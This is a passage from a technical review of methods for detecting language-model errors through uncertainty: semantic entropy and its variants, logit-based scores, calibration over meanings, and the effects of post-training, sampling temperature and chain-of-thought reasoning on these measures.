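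The method needs no token probabilities. It must compare every pair of answers, but the matrix calculation adds very little compute relative to generating and comparing the answers. Nikitin and colleagues report better results than earlier methods across 60 combinations of tasks and models. Hoche and colleagues tested semantic entropy and kernel language entropy, each with an NLI operator and with their own encoder, which separates the benefit of a better aggregator from the benefit of a better operator.

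| Aggregator | AUROC with the usual operator | AUROC with the trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel language entropy, heat kernel | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Von Neumann entropy of cosine similarities | 0.679 | 0.759 |

Replacing semantic entropy's clusters with a kernel raises its AUROC by 0.067, while replacing its operator with a trained encoder raises it by 0.116. Once the encoder is in place, the kernel adds only another 0.030, so much of the kernel's advantage in this test came from compensating for a poor operator.

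A kernel can't correct an operator that gives contradictory answers a high similarity. If three answers name three different cities and the encoder gives each pair a similarity of 0.91, the von Neumann entropy is 0.27 nats, instead of the 1.10 nats it would be if each pair had a similarity of zero.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes another method that avoids clusters, semantic nearest neighbour entropy, which dates from 2025. It works directly from how similar each answer is to its nearest neighbours among the samples. Dentan and colleagues' KTC method applies von Neumann entropy to single tokens by building a kernel over the candidates for the next token instead of over whole answers.

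### Estimating entropy from few samples

Discrete semantic entropy is zero after two matching answers and also after ten, although ten are much better evidence. Ciosek and colleagues consider every distribution over meanings that could have produced the sample, weight each by its plausibility, and average their entropies. Suppose there are $K$ possible meanings, and $c_j$ of the $N$ samples have meaning $j$. Their belief about the true probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameters are $\alpha+c_1,\ldots,\alpha+c_K$, where the constant $\alpha$ works like a few imaginary samples of each meaning. The expected entropy is

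$$\mathbb{E}[h]=\psi(K\alpha+N+1)-\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha+c_j}{K\alpha+N}\,\psi(\alpha+c_j+1)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. With $K=3$ and $\alpha=1$, two matching answers give 0.78 nats and ten give 0.47.

The probabilities of the sampled answers narrow the estimate further. If the model gives the string "Astana" a probability of 0.9, then the meaning *Astana* has a probability of at least 0.9, because other wordings can only add to it. With three possible meanings, the entropy is then at most 0.39 nats. The method can therefore produce a useful score from a single sample. The bound is much looser for long sentences, because any exact wording has a tiny probability even when nearly all the probability falls on one meaning.

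The number of possible meanings is unknown in practice, so Ciosek and colleagues use 200 separate questions to estimate how often each number occurs, then average over the possible numbers. They can also keep sampling until the variance of the entropy estimate falls below a chosen limit, which gives harder questions more samples.

They tested three models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B, on four of the datasets from the *Nature* paper. With two samples per question, the Bayesian estimate had an average AUROC of 0.749, compared with 0.677 for counting. With five samples, the averages were closer, at 0.781 and 0.765. Two samples weren't always the best use of the computation, since on Mistral P(True) did better on NQ and the log-likelihood of a single answer did better on SQuAD.

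A simpler correction estimates how many meanings the sample missed. In the Good–Turing version that Pawar and colleagues use, $K$ observed meanings, of which $n_1$ appear only once, imply

$$\widehat K=\frac{KN}{N-n_1}$$

meanings in total. The Kazakhstan sample, with clusters of six, three and one, gives 3.3. But ten matching answers give exactly 1, so the correction changes nothing when the sample is unanimous. Pawar and colleagues tested two corrections of this kind on GPT-5.4, and neither moved AUROC by more than 0.025 on any of seven datasets.

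Semantic entropy probes do not require sampling multiple answers when a user asks a question. Kossen and colleagues train a classifier to predict, from a model's hidden states, whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Because semantic entropy is the training target, a probe also learns to give low scores to errors that the model repeats in every sample.

### When every sample has the same wrong meaning

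None of these revisions is designed for a model that repeats one wrong answer. A good clustering operator puts all the samples in one cluster. The kernel then has a single non-zero eigenvalue and an entropy of zero, and the Bayesian estimate keeps falling as the model gives more matching answers.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models also make confident errors on questions they can answer correctly, so such errors do not always arise because the model learned something false. They selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly every time, with both greedy decoding and sampling, and then put the same questions in a distracting context. In one version, the user writes like a child who needs help with a school project. In the other, two students named Alice and Bob are taking a hard test, and the text contains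 small deliberate mistakes. Each prompt also included a solved example to steer the model towards the right answer.

Simhi and colleagues kept the questions that the model now got wrong and measured its certainty by the probability of the first token, the probability gap between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers, using equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

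Instruction tuning raised confidence in wrong answers. The most confident 20% or so of wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral 7B model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. Gemma 2 27B's certainty in its wrong answers was about the same as the smaller 9B version's, and in some cases slightly higher.

The confident errors also tended to recur on the same questions across the two contexts. Simhi and colleagues measured this overlap by dividing the number of questions with confident errors in both contexts by the number with confident errors in at least one. For Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap was 27% when they measured certainty by token probability and 17% when they used semantic entropy. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by about 3%, so chance can't explain the overlap.

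The Alice and Bob prompt contains deliberate mistakes meant to cause errors, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. They are also percentages of the wrong answers, not of all answers. Simhi and colleagues used the 2023 formula for semantic entropy, which has since been replaced, so their semantic entropy results are weaker evidence than their token probability results.

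The experiment suggests that asking the question again without the distracting context could reveal errors that repeated sampling misses. The models had answered these questions correctly without that context, so their answers would have changed. Repeated sampling changes only the random seed and keeps the context that causes the error.

### Using logits instead of probabilities

*Semantic Energy* uses the overall level of the logits, which the softmax function removes, to try to tell whether an answer is right when all the sampled answers agree. The method assumes that logits are higher when a model has seen more training data like the current text. It defines a token's energy as its negative logit, borrowing the term from physics, where low-energy states are more stable.

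The method samples and clusters answers as semantic entropy does. If $n$ is the number of samples, $T_i$ is the length of answer $i$ and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its token at position $t$, the uncertainty of cluster $C_k$ is

$$U(C_k)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in C_k}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}z_{i,t}$$

Suppose a model gives five matching answers to each of two questions, with a mean logit of 30 for the first question and 18 for the second. Semantic entropy is zero for both, but their energies are −30 and −18, so the second answer counts as less certain. Energy also depends on cluster size. If only three of the five answers to the first question had matched, their cluster would have scored −18. A minority answer to that question would have its own energy score, whereas semantic entropy gives one score for the whole question.

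The experiments covered two models, Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, on TriviaQA and the Chinese question set CSQA. Across all questions, Semantic Energy raised AUROC by 0.028 to 0.059. The next table covers only the questions whose samples formed one cluster, where semantic entropy always has an AUROC of 0.5.

| Model and dataset | Share of unanimous answers that were wrong | AUROC of Semantic Energy | Wrong answers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of right ones |
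|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 44% | 0.667 | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 25% | 0.621 | 87% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 23% | 0.589 | 88% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 14% | 0.658 | 83% |

Logits therefore carry a little information about errors that semantic entropy misses completely, but a system set to keep nearly all of its right answers would still accept at least four fifths of the wrong ones.

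The theory behind the method is also shaky. The standard training loss depends only on probabilities, which don't change when all the logits rise or fall by the same amount, so it doesn't directly set the logits' overall level. *Semantic Energy* acknowledges that logits resemble energies only because of indirect effects of initialisation and regularisation. The paper also claims that semantic entropy measures only randomness in generation and misses a lack of knowledge. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that semantic entropy fell sharply once Llama 2 could read the relevant passage. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that semantic entropy misses a lack of knowledge when that lack doesn't make the answers vary.

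### Combining token and semantic evidence

Commercial providers rarely expose logits, but some return token probabilities. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY tested whether token probabilities could cover the cases that semantic entropy misses. They used GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, including trivia, financial facts, summaries and handwritten cheques.

Their simplest score, TopK, doesn't use meaning at all:

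$$U_{\text{TopK}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H_i+\text{Var}_i(\bar\ell_i)$$

Here $H_i$ is the mean token entropy of answer $i$, computed over the few candidate tokens that the interface returns, and $\bar\ell_i$ is the answer's mean token log-probability. The second term measures how much the model's confidence, $\bar\ell_i$, varies across samples.

CoCoA, a method from 2025, multiplies the uncertainty of the answer the user sees, $u(y^*)$, by its average difference in meaning from the samples:

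$$U_{\text{CoCoA}}=u(y^*)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-s(y^*,y_i)\big]$$

Multiplying the two factors brings back the original problem in the extreme case where every sample is identical to the answer. The second factor is then zero, so the score is zero however uncertain the tokens were.

Pawar and colleagues also trained two classifiers on labelled answers. The first, Gated, uses a semantic score when the answers form several clusters and a classifier over token features when they form only one. The second, Stacked, gives both kinds of feature to one classifier for every question.

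The share of hallucinated answers whose samples formed a single cluster ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on the financial summaries. These figures probably overstate how often the models repeated the same error, because Pawar and colleagues clustered answers by the cosine similarity of general text embeddings, with thresholds between 0.80 and 0.95. Hoche and colleagues had measured a mean similarity of 0.91 between contradictory answers using a similarity measure of that kind. Two long summaries that differ in one figure could easily end up in the same cluster.

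Results for GPT-5.4 on the financial summaries support this reading. Standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492, while von Neumann entropy reached 0.750 from the same similarity matrix. The samples must have differed in ways that the clustering did not capture. On GPT-4.1-mini, however, von Neumann entropy reached only 0.468 on the same dataset.

Token evidence often helped when semantic clusters did not. On GPT-4.1-mini's answers about finance and law, semantic entropy scored 0.508, TopK 0.747 and the best version of Stacked 0.763. GPT-5.4's interface returned only one candidate per token, so the entropy term in TopK was zero. TopK's other term, the variation in confidence between samples, still scored 0.745 on SQuAD and 0.812 on the cheques, compared with 0.481 and 0.500 respectively for semantic entropy.

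Stacked had the highest AUROC or tied for it in 11 of 26 combinations of models and datasets, and came within 0.05 of the best in 20. It needs labelled examples from the task where it will be used, and Pawar and colleagues didn't test whether it transfers to a new task. The datasets were small, with 30 to 200 questions each, and on every dataset the best method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's.

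Some confident, repeated errors still went undetected. Among questions with a single cluster, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinated answers than for the others on six of the seven datasets (all except SQuAD). But between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, scored below the median of the non-hallucinated ones. An uninformative score would put about 50% there.

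## How training and sampling temperature change the scores

Two models can be equally likely to get a question right and still have very different entropies. Post-training often makes a model's answers more alike, and so does a low sampling temperature.

### Confidence in a meaning

A base model learns only to predict text, and its training loss never directly scores the total probability of all the ways to say "Paris". But in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that this total often matches how frequently the answer is right.

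They start with a collapsing function $B$, which takes a question $x$ and an answer string $s$ and returns one of $K$ classes. A semantic collapsing function puts "Paris" and "It's Paris" in the same class. The probability of a class $k$ is the sum over its strings:

$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{s\,:\,B(x,s)=k}p(s\mid x)$$

Semantic confidence is the probability of the commonest class, $c(x)=\max_k\pi_x(k)$. If three wordings of "Paris" have a total probability of 0.9, as in the earlier example, semantic confidence is 0.9. The model is calibrated over meanings if, for every value of $c$,

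$$\Pr\big(\text{the commonest class is right}\mid c(x)=c\big)=c$$

This is the usual definition of calibration, applied to the most common meaning. To estimate semantic confidence, researchers sample answers and count how many have each meaning, as they do for discrete semantic entropy, but they use only the most common meaning's share of the answers.

### Calibration and the training loss

Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every string in the most common class by 0.6/0.7 (0.857), and of every other string by 0.4/0.3 (1.333), would lower the model's average loss, which is the negative log-probability of the reference answer. The loss would rise by 0.154 nats on the 60% of questions where the most common class is right and fall by 0.288 nats on the other 40%, for an average decrease of 0.023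 nats.

Nakkiran and colleagues define a whole family of such adjustments. Each one has a function $\delta$ that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every level of confidence:

$$\tilde p(s\mid x)\propto\begin{cases}p(s\mid x)\,e^{\delta(c(x))}&\text{if }s\text{ is in the commonest class}\\p(s\mid x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the example, $\delta(0.7)$ is −0.44. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over the classes of $B$ if and only if no adjustment in this family lowers its expected loss.

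The proof depends on how the loss changes when the adjustment is very small. Let $a$ be 1 if the commonest class is right and 0 if it is wrong. As the adjustment grows from zero, the expected loss starts to change at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(c)\,(c-a)\big]$$

In a calibrated model, $c-a$ averages zero at every level of confidence, so this rate is zero for every $\delta$. Because the loss is convex in the adjustment, a zero slope means that the loss is at its minimum and no adjustment can lower it. In a miscalibrated model, $c-a$ has a non-zero average at some level of confidence. Giving $\delta$ the opposite sign to that average at that level, and setting it to zero elsewhere, lowers the loss.

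The theorem holds for any collapsing function, including one that sorts answers by their first letter, so it can't by itself explain why real models would be calibrated over meanings in particular.

### What is still a conjecture

The full explanation needs two more steps, and Nakkiran and colleagues have proved only weaker versions of them. One is that if a model could easily learn an adjustment that lowers its loss, pretraining should already have taught it. Earlier theoretical work supports this for families of networks in which slightly larger networks can represent the adjustments, but nobody has proved it for the way language models are trained.

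The other step is that a model can easily learn to adjust the probabilities of different meanings when it can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing. A language model can change the probability of a finished answer only by changing the probability of each token, beginning with the first.

Suppose a model opens its answer with "Paris" (0.4), "The" (0.4) or "Lyon" (0.2), and that replies beginning with "The" name Paris 75% of the time. Its semantic confidence in Paris is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.7. To bring this down to 0.6, it has to lower "Paris" to 0.34 and "The" to 0.39, and raise "Lyon" to 0.27. The right change for "The" depends on how often that opening leads to Paris, so the model needs this information before it names a city.

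Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small circuit added to the model could make these changes if it had access to the probability of the most common class at each point in the answer. This shows that a model could represent the adjustment, but not that it would learn to do so in training.

They tested the idea with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute because it trains only a small add-on to a model. They trained the add-on to produce answers immediately after the question, in the same proportions as the original model's final answers, whether or not those were correct. They did this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model and three styles of answer. Models whose answers were easy to predict in this way also tended to be well calibrated. This is modest support for the explanation, since there were only 15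 results, all from one model family on one dataset.

The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. On TruthfulQA, where the popular answer is often false, a model that predicts text well could give a false answer a high probability, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration there. However, Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on the version with lettered answer options.

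### Tests on base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five solved examples and asked for a concise answer, a complete sentence or, in mathematics only, a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer.

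They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. A program extracted the final number or expression from most of the mathematics answers. For factual questions answered in sentences, another language model extracted the short answers and grouped equivalent ones.

| Style of answer | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Concise or sentence | Nearly all well calibrated | Often overconfident |
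| Chain of thought, GSM8K | Underconfident | Underconfident |
| Chain of thought, OpenMathInstruct-2 | Underconfident | Overconfident |

Asking for a sentence instead of a phrase made little difference to base models' calibration, as the theory predicts, because this changes the wording but not the model's distribution over meanings. Size also made little difference, and even base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. On lettered questions, by contrast, Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size. A weak model can be calibrated by having low confidence in answers that are usually wrong.

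Chain of thought breaks the proposed mechanism because the model often can't predict its final answer until it has done the working. The base models were underconfident in a particular way. On a typical GSM8K problem, the commonest answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%. If 30 of 50 chains end in the right number and the other 20 make assorted slips, semantic confidence is 0.6. If the commonest answer is right on nearly every such problem, a confidence of 0.6 corresponds to an accuracy near 1. The same base models were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately, so the subject itself wasn't the cause. (Token entropy inside the chain is a separate measurement, with problems of its own.)

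### How post-training causes overconfidence

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example replies with the same loss as pretraining, so the theory can still apply afterwards. It no longer applies after direct preference optimisation (DPO) or reinforcement learning, because these methods optimise a different objective.

Rewarding a model only for being right can make it overconfident. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and the only alternative has a 40% chance. A model that gives each answer with those probabilities is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model that always gives the first answer is right 60% of the time, so training favours it, even though its semantic confidence is 1.

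Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this, but results from one older model can't show that DPO always has this effect.

Researchers had already seen similar damage on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report* compared the model's calibration on option letters before and after post-training, and Nakkiran and colleagues cite it as evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback harms calibration. The 2025 tests extended the finding to answers that a model can word in many ways.

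### Less varied answers

Entropy also falls after post-training because the samples become more alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced this through 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released the model at every stage of training. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers drew 16 outputs at temperature 0.6 and used the average distance between text embeddings to measure how much the final answers differed in meaning.

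The comparison covers three lines of training that start from the same base model. Think is trained on long reasoning traces, Instruct is trained on a wider mix of replies without the traces, and RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

| Line of training | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
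|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

SFT caused most of the diversity loss in Think, probably because only two teacher models wrote the reasoning traces it was trained on. Instruct lost much more diversity than Think during DPO. The stage at which diversity falls therefore seems to depend on the training data as well as the method. Making the Think models answer without reasoning didn't restore the diversity.

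A model can lose diversity without losing calibration, because its samples should agree more as it makes fewer mistakes. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct outputs only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so most of it came from removing wrong programs. On mathematics, 57–64% remained, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% did. RL-Zero kept its diversity but was much less accurate, with its versions solving 50–61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think.

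Wrong answers that become more uniform are a concern for error detection. On TruthfulQA, every model was less accurate when using the most common of the 16 answers than when using a single greedy answer, because the models converged on the misconceptions that the questions target.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how post-training affects semantic clusters. With ten samples per question, all the answers fell into one cluster, making semantic entropy zero, on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the post-trained version. The rate was much lower for the post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B (5.5%) and Mistral 7B (1.0%).

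Those rates also depend heavily on the clustering method. Of 790 TruthfulQA questions, 40% had a single cluster of answers when Liu compared the words in the answers, and 79% did when comparing embeddings. The second figure may be too high, since general embeddings tend to put contradictory answers in the same cluster.

Token entropy fell too, but not to zero. On another series of base, SFT and DPO models, Liu measured average token entropies of 1.175, 1.055 and 0.776 nats. A threshold of 1 nat would be below the average for the base model and above it for the DPO model, so a threshold fitted to one version shouldn't carry over to another. On the TruthfulQA questions with a single cluster by word comparison, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603, while semantic entropy's was necessarily 0.5. Over the whole dataset, token entropy did little better than chance, at 0.52, so the remaining signal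 is weak. Liu's paper is a single-author preprint.

Story writing shows a similar loss of variety. In an experiment in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), models continued "Once upon a time" and the researchers labelled features of each story, such as its location. The entropy of those labels was much lower for instruction-tuned models than for base models. In most tests, it was lower still for larger instruction-tuned models.

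### Training a model to vary its answers

Further training might restore variety lost in post-training. In a pilot test for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) found that Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the same wrong answer in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD.

Two attempted remedies are Diverse SFT, which pairs each training question with several paraphrases of the right answer, and Diverse DPO, which trains the model to prefer a list of varied paraphrases to a list of near-copies. Both methods teach the model to vary its wording but not its facts. The hope is that more varied wording will expose disagreement when the model has no firm answer, while firm answers will keep the same meaning.

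Using both methods raised the AUROC of semantic entropy in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, by 0.049 on average. But ordinary SFT, with no added variety, raised it by 0.024 on average, so only about half of the gain can come from the diversity training. The gain was largest for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where AUROC rose from 0.732 to 0.803 with ordinary SFT and to 0.839 with the full method. The model's accuracy on that dataset fell sharply, from 58.8% to 52.8%. Diverse DPO alone left Qwen's TriviaQA accuracy unchanged and still reached an AUROC of 0.807.

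### The arithmetic of temperature

Temperature changes the spread of a distribution without any training. The model divides each logit by a temperature $\tau$ before applying the softmax, which is the same as raising every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and renormalising:

$$p_\tau(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_w e^{z_w/\tau}}=\frac{p(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_w p(w)^{1/\tau}}$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.1 raises their ratio from 1.5 to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The table shows the effect on this pair and on a more certain one.

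| Temperature | 0.6 and 0.4 become | Entropy (nats) | 0.9 and 0.1 become | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.983 and 0.017 | 0.09 | 1.000 and 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.692 and 0.308 | 0.62 | 0.988 and 0.012 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.600 and 0.400 | 0.67 | 0.900 and 0.100 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.551 and 0.449 | 0.69 | 0.750 and 0.250 | 0.56 |

The first pair is more uncertain than the second at any given temperature. But the first has an entropy of 0.09 nats at temperature 0.1, while the second has 0.33 nats at temperature 1. Someone comparing those two values would wrongly conclude that the model was more confident in the first answer.

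No constant factor converts entropies from one temperature to another, because temperature affects some distributions much more than others. Changing the temperature can even reverse the order of two entropies, so it can also change AUROC. Suppose one position has two tokens with probability 0.5 each, and another has one token at 0.6 and forty at 0.01 each. At temperature 1, their entropies are 0.69 and 2.15 nats. At temperature 0.5, the first position still has 0.69 nats, but the second has only 0.10, because its forty unlikely tokens have almost no probability left.

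Temperature also affects calibration. If a model choosing between two answers gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, sampling at temperature 0.1 produces that answer 98% of the time without making it more accurate. Pretraining fits the model's probabilities at temperature 1, so the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts calibration at that temperature. A higher temperature may be better for an overconfident model. If the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 but is right only 75% of the time, a temperature of 2 lowers that probability to 0.75.

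### Choosing and reporting a temperature

In a sampling method, a small change in the token probabilities can greatly change the number of clusters. Suppose a model's first token is "Astana" with probability 0.6 or "Almaty" with probability 0.4. The chance that ten samples all agree, which makes semantic entropy zero, is 0.6% at temperature 1 and 84% at temperature 0.1. This is a reason to sample at temperature 1 and grade a separate low-temperature answer, as Farquhar and colleagues and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* do.

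An answer generated separately at low temperature can be wrong even when most of the samples are right. Suppose "Almaty" has probability 0.4, while three wordings of the correct answer, Astana, each with a different first token, have 0.2 each. At temperature 1, Astana is the most common meaning, with a total probability of 0.6. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "Almaty" rises to 0.57, and greedy decoding always gives "Almaty".

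Some tests suggest that very low temperatures make detection worse. In one test in *Inv-Entropy* (2025), a detection score for semantic entropy rose from 0.548 at temperature 0.3 to 0.699 at 1 and 0.773 at 1.4. Very high temperatures can also make detection worse. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) reports that semantic nearest neighbour entropy had a lower AUROC at temperatures 0.5 and 2 than at temperatures between them. A high temperature also doesn't always restore lost variety. In Liu's TruthfulQA test, the share of questions with one cluster fell from 62% at temperature 0.3 to 40% at 1, but was still 38% at 1.5.

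In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fitted the temperature to data instead of choosing it by convention. They tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions with short answers. To set the temperature, they used a separate set of questions with known answers and chose the single value that minimised a loss on the answer tokens, such as the ordinary negative log-likelihood. They then sampled at that temperature and clustered the answers as usual.

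The fitted temperature gave better calibration over meanings than fixed choices such as 0.5, and it made semantic entropy better at detecting errors. The single fitted temperature also outperformed methods with many more parameters, including one that learns a different temperature for every token position. Lamb and colleagues found that this method overfitted to filler words. A single temperature is less prone to this, and it never changes which token is most probable. The fit guarantees only that no other single temperature would do better on the fitting data, so calibration over meanings still has to be tested.

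The probabilities a program receives may also differ from those used to generate the text. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) reports that OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a widely used program for running models, typically return log-probabilities at temperature 1 whatever the sampling temperature. If a user samples at 0.1, the model may choose a token with probability 0.983 while the interface returns 0.6. The temperature-1 value is more useful for detecting errors, but it doesn't show how often the token would appear in repeated samples at 0.1.

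The text still depends on the sampling temperature. At 0.1, the model nearly always begins with its most probable opening, so even log-probabilities computed at temperature 1 describe only token positions in answers that begin that way. If software returns only the low-temperature probabilities, running the finished answer through the model again at temperature 1 recovers the original probabilities. A reported entropy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the temperature used to generate the text and the temperature used to compute the probabilities.

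## Reasoning: entropy along a chain of thought and at the final answer

Three quantities can indicate uncertainty when a model reasons before answering: the entropy at each token of the reasoning, the confidence in the answer span once the reasoning is written, and how often the final answers agree when the model solves the same problem several times. The three can differ widely on a single problem.

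### One problem measured three ways

Suppose a model has to work out how many seats are in a theatre with 17 rows of 24. It writes "First, 17 × 20 = 340. Next, 17 × 4 = 68. The total is 340 + 68 = 408. Answer: 408." The table gives invented probabilities for five tokens in this response, treating each number as one token.

| Token | Probability | Alternatives | Entropy | What the choice affects |
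|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | "We" 0.30, "The" 0.20 | 1.03 | Phrasing |
| 20 | 0.60 | "25" 0.40 | 0.67 | Method |
| 68 | 0.80 | "58" 0.20 | 0.50 | Whether the answer is right |
| 408, in the sum | 0.99 | "398" 0.01 | 0.06 | Whether the answer is right |
| 408, after "Answer:" | 0.999 | "398" 0.001 | 0.01 | Copying the result |

The alternative "25" starts a valid shortcut, because 17 × 25 = 425 and 425 − 17 = 408. The two highest entropies therefore come from harmless choices, and the one place where the model might easily go wrong has the third highest.

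Suppose the model samples "58" instead of "68". It continues "340 + 58 = 398. Answer: 398", and the last number again has a probability of 0.999, so confidence in the answer span is the same for the right chain and the wrong one.

The entropy at the mistake is also the same in both chains (0.50 nats), because entropy describes the distribution before the model picks a token. But the log-probability of the token it picked is −0.22 for "68" and −1.61 for "58".

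Measuring agreement between final answers requires running the model more times. If nine of ten chains end in 408 and one ends in 398, the most common answer has a share of 0.9, and the entropy over final answers is 0.33 nats. Chains that reach the same answer count as agreeing, even if some used the shortcut and others didn't.

### Why the final answer looks certain

The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $x$ is an average over all the chains $r$ that the model could write:

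$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,r)$$

Confidence in the answer span is $p(a\mid x,r)$ for the one chain the model wrote, while agreement among repeated chains estimates $p(a\mid x)$. In the example, 60% of chains include the step 17 × 4, and a fifth of those get 58 instead of 68, so about 12% of all chains end in 398 this way. But in each of those chains, 398 has a probability of 0.999 because the line above already contains it.

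The entropy over answers splits in the same way:

$$H(A\mid x)=I(A;R\mid x)+\mathbb{E}_r\big[H(A\mid x,r)\big]$$

The first term is the uncertainty that depends on which chain the model writes. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the chain is finished, and it is close to zero when the chain has stated a result. Answer tokens from a single chain can reflect only the second term.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on multiple-choice exams. The researchers compared direct answers with answers given after step-by-step reasoning, and used the probabilities of the option letters to detect errors. The models were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained for reasoning. The entropies in the table are on the paper's own scale.

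| Model and exam | Accuracy, direct → reasoning | Answer entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% → 87.9% | 67.7 → 4.9 | 0.782 → 0.702 |
| R1-Distill, CommonsenseQA | 59.3% → 72.4% | 82.6 → 5.5 | 0.731 → 0.683 |
| R1-Distill, MMLU | 54.6% → 77.4% | 80.7 → 10.6 | 0.718 → 0.642 |
| Llama 3.1, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 97.7% | 24.0 → 6.6 | 0.860 → 0.774 |
| Llama 3.1, CommonsenseQA | 90.2% → 95.0% | 26.3 → 13.5 | 0.798 → 0.747 |
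| Llama 3.1, MMLU | 80.8% → 91.6% | 46.9 → 21.4 | 0.800 → 0.761 |

Reasoning made both models more accurate and more confident, but their confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. With direct answers, wrong choices tended to have lower probabilities. After reasoning, R1-Distill gave its wrong choices on ARC-Challenge probabilities about as high as the rest. It also had lower entropy than Llama on every exam while making more mistakes. (Llama's MMLU scores look high for a model of its size, so the direction of these changes is more trustworthy than the exact figures.)

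Reasoning can make a model more accurate even as AUROC falls. R1-Distill's error rate on ARC-Challenge fell from 32.6% without reasoning to 12.1% with it, and this improvement may explain some of the drop in AUROC. If reasoning mostly corrects the answers a model was unsure of, the remaining errors will be the confident ones, which were already hard to detect.

Falling entropy can't be the whole explanation either. Cheng and colleagues also tried least-to-most prompting, which has the model break a problem into simpler ones. On CommonsenseQA, this raised Llama's entropy slightly, from 26.3 to 27.8, but AUROC still fell from 0.798 to 0.762.

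### Forking tokens

If the answer tokens carry little information, we can look at the reasoning instead. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote in its reasoning mode. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. In nats, 0.672 is about the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two tokens.

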